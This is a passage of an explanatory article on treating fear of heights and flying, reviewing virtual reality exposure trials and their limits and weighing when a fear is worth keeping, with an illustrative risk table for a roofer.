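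Several measures seem to help. People afraid of spiders did better in the long run when the gaps between sessions grew longer, and in another study people who mentally reviewed what they had learned were less afraid in a new setting. It is uncertain whether the newer approach works better than plain exposure overall. The dissertation *Great expectations* found that its refinements brought no better results for post-traumatic stress disorder, while *Examination of the Benefits of Inhibitory Retrieval Strategies and Associated Mechanisms* concluded from a review that they do carry over from the laboratory to therapy. In a study of more than 8,000 exposures by 605 patients, cited by Rosenberg and colleagues, patients did better when their expectations of disaster fell, but the size of the surprise did not predict improvement. Practising alone and in varied places is still worth doing, since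 it adds little effort and matches the conditions in which the person will later need to be calm.

### Trials for heights and flying

The best-known trial is by Freeman, Haselton and colleagues (2018), in *Automated psychological therapy using immersive virtual reality*. They recruited 100 adults in Oxfordshire by radio advertisement. Most had acrophobia, and on average they had been afraid of heights for 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned 49 to the treatment and 51 to usual care, which in every case meant no treatment. A virtual coach led the treated people up through a virtual ten-storey office building, where they rescued a cat from a tree or threw balls over the edge while testing their predictions about what would happen. On average they spent about two hours in the headset over two weeks.

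On a questionnaire scored from 16 to 80, the treated group's average fell from 52.5 to 28.1, while the untreated group's fell from 54.2 to 53.0. The effect size (d) was 2.0, meaning the gap between the groups was two standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person was less afraid than about 98 per cent of the untreated group. The improvement remained two weeks after treatment ended, when 38 of the 49 treated people had at least halved their fear score, compared with none of the 51 untreated people.

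This large effect should be discounted somewhat because everyone knew which group they were in, the results came from questionnaires instead of tests at real heights, and the company that owned the software helped fund and design the trial. *Virtual reality therapy reduces fear of heights*, a summary by NIHR, the public research funder that also supported the trial, adds that people who answer a radio advertisement may be more receptive than others.

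Bentz and colleagues answered one of these objections by testing people on a lookout tower. Participants scored one point for each platform they reached and another for looking down from it for ten seconds, up to a maximum of 28. One hour with the app gave no detectable advantage over an hour of virtual reality without heights. The app users then completed six more half-hour sessions at home. Three to five weeks after the last session, they scored 14.4 on average and the comparison group scored 7.1, an effect size of 1.3. But that result covers only the 47 people who completed the second stage. When the researchers included nearly everyone they had assigned, the effect size was 0.53, which is probably closer to what someone who downloads such an app should expect.

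The newest heights trial is less encouraging. In *Effect of virtual reality (VR) technology on anxiety control and acrophobia reduction*, Breen, Osmani and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 120 Iranian students with acrophobia to virtual heights or to no treatment. The treated group was less afraid immediately afterwards, but a month later the groups no longer differed significantly. It is unclear how much treatment the students had, because the abstract describes a single exposure and the methods describe eight half-hour sessions over four weeks. The researchers also barred the students from real heights during those weeks, which, on the competing-memory account, would make the gains less likely to last.

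*Innovative virtual reality exposure therapy for anxiety and posttraumatic stress disorder* (Chang, Arifin and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 randomised trials with 1,649 people, covering many phobias and anxiety disorders. Virtual exposure reduced phobia symptoms by 0.98 standard deviations and increased people's willingness to approach what they feared by 0.62 standard deviations, though the true figure for approach could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 1.12. Some trials compared virtual exposure with a waiting list and others with real-life exposure, so the averages probably understate the gain over doing nothing. Sessions shorter than an hour were associated with larger effects, but this does not make very short sessions a good idea, since Nesse notes that brief exposures fail to cure simple phobias, while exposures lasting from many minutes to hours work reliably.

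Real heights seem to work about as well as virtual ones. Freeman and colleagues cite a trial in which 33 people had three one-hour sessions with one or the other. Both groups improved equally, and the gains lasted six months. A trial of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, so a moderate advantage for either would have gone unnoticed.

The evidence for treating fear of flying is weaker than the evidence for heights. Breen and colleagues describe a study of 26 people in Tehran, some of whom had five weekly hours of virtual flights. Those people coped better with flying afterwards, but the study was not a full randomised trial. Freeman and colleagues cite two follow-ups of treated people, one after a year and another after three, as signs that gains can last.

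Fear of heights usually persists if left alone. Kapfhammer, Fitz and colleagues (2016), in *Visual height intolerance and acrophobia*, questioned 574 Germans who had experienced it. After the first episode it had improved in 31 per cent, stayed the same in 52 per cent and worsened in 13 per cent (the rest could not say). Nearly half said it had spread to other kinds of height. They answered by telephone from memory, and may have misjudged how their fear had changed over the years. But the average score in Freeman and colleagues' untreated group also fell by only about 3 per cent in a month, which gives no reason to expect a quick recovery.

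Only 14 per cent of the Germans had sought help, and about two thirds of those who did noticed no change. Their doctors had mostly prescribed medication or given general advice, so this result doesn't show whether exposure works. About 36 per cent had found their own ways of confronting heights, which helped them reduce or even overcome the fear.

### Acting while still afraid

A person can act against a fear without losing it first, often just by deciding in advance. A traveller who is afraid of flying can look at the risk figures at home, where she has time to think. At the gate she has the same information, but she is also afraid. She can set a rule beforehand, such as flying to any town more than 100 miles away by interstate, and list what would make her reconsider, such as an official safety warning about the airline. Setting the length of an exposure session in advance works in a similar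 way, because the patient does not have to decide whether to leave when he most wants to.

Rules work well for precautions too. A roofer who decides each morning whether a job is short enough to skip the harness will sometimes be deciding while tired or late. A rule of always wearing it above six feet removes those decisions, though it adds a few needless minutes to the safest jobs.

A passenger who only wants to get to one wedding can hold a friend's hand throughout the flight, but if he wants to stop being afraid, he should plan some flights without the friend. Experts disagree about medication. Nesse suggests that drugs which block panic attacks may let an oversensitive fear response settle, because each attack makes the next more likely. Craske and colleagues warn that a patient may come to rely on a sedative as a sign of safety and be as frightened as ever without it.

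A person can also keep a fear that does little harm. Nesse observes that many people with a phobia of snakes live in cities and almost never see a snake. Someone who dislikes glass platforms misses a few views. The traveller's fear does more harm. If her dread is as bad as losing $150, she drives, at a cost of $122. If practice brought the dread down to $50, she would fly and be $72 better off on each journey. With two return visits a year, she would gain $288, which would soon repay a few hours of treatment. Fears of heights often spread, so it also makes sense to check every year or so whether a harmless one has begun to limit what a person does.

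### When removing a fear would do harm

Nesse's point about the body's other defences applies to fear. A defence that doctors have blocked safely many times may still be needed the next time. Doctors can usually block pain, fever, coughing or vomiting safely, as when they relieve the discomfort of a cold, because the defence is often responding to nothing or because other defences are enough. But codeine can suppress a cough so well that the patient gets pneumonia, and doctors should not give drugs against diarrhoea to someone infected with *Shigella* bacteria. Blocking a fever prolongs chickenpox slightly, and Nesse, writing in 2005, did not know how it affected influenza. People born unable to feel pain die in early adulthood.

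Whether it is safe to lose a fear depends on whether the danger is present and, if so, what else protects the person. On a sound platform with a high railing, a visitor who loses the fear of heights is still protected. At an unguarded edge, that fear may be the only protection. When Shang and colleagues silenced the fear of heights in mice, most of the mice did not stop at the edge.

A roofer is in between. Suppose, for illustration, that with neither fear nor harness he would have a fatal fall on 10 working days in a million, that fear prevents 80 per cent of those falls by keeping him back from the edge, and that a harness prevents 80 per cent of whatever falls remain:

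| | Without harness | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| Without fear | 10 | 2 |
| With fear | 2 | 0.4 |

Losing the fear adds 8 deaths per million days if he works without a harness and 1.6 if he wears one. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the fear is worth $80 a day without the harness and $16 a day with it. He should put on the harness first, and then want to lose the fear only if the slow work and bad nights cost him more than $16 a day. If the fear also makes him stiff and unsteady, it prevents fewer falls, and the case for reducing it is stronger.

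Nesse also warns against the opposite mistake of withholding treatment because defences are useful in general, when much of the suffering they cause is unnecessary. Exposure has an advantage over a drug that dulls all fear at once, because what people unlearn in one setting carries over only partly to others. This is a nuisance to patients but leaves them some protection. Someone who has practised on railed balconies will probably still feel uneasy on a bare ledge.
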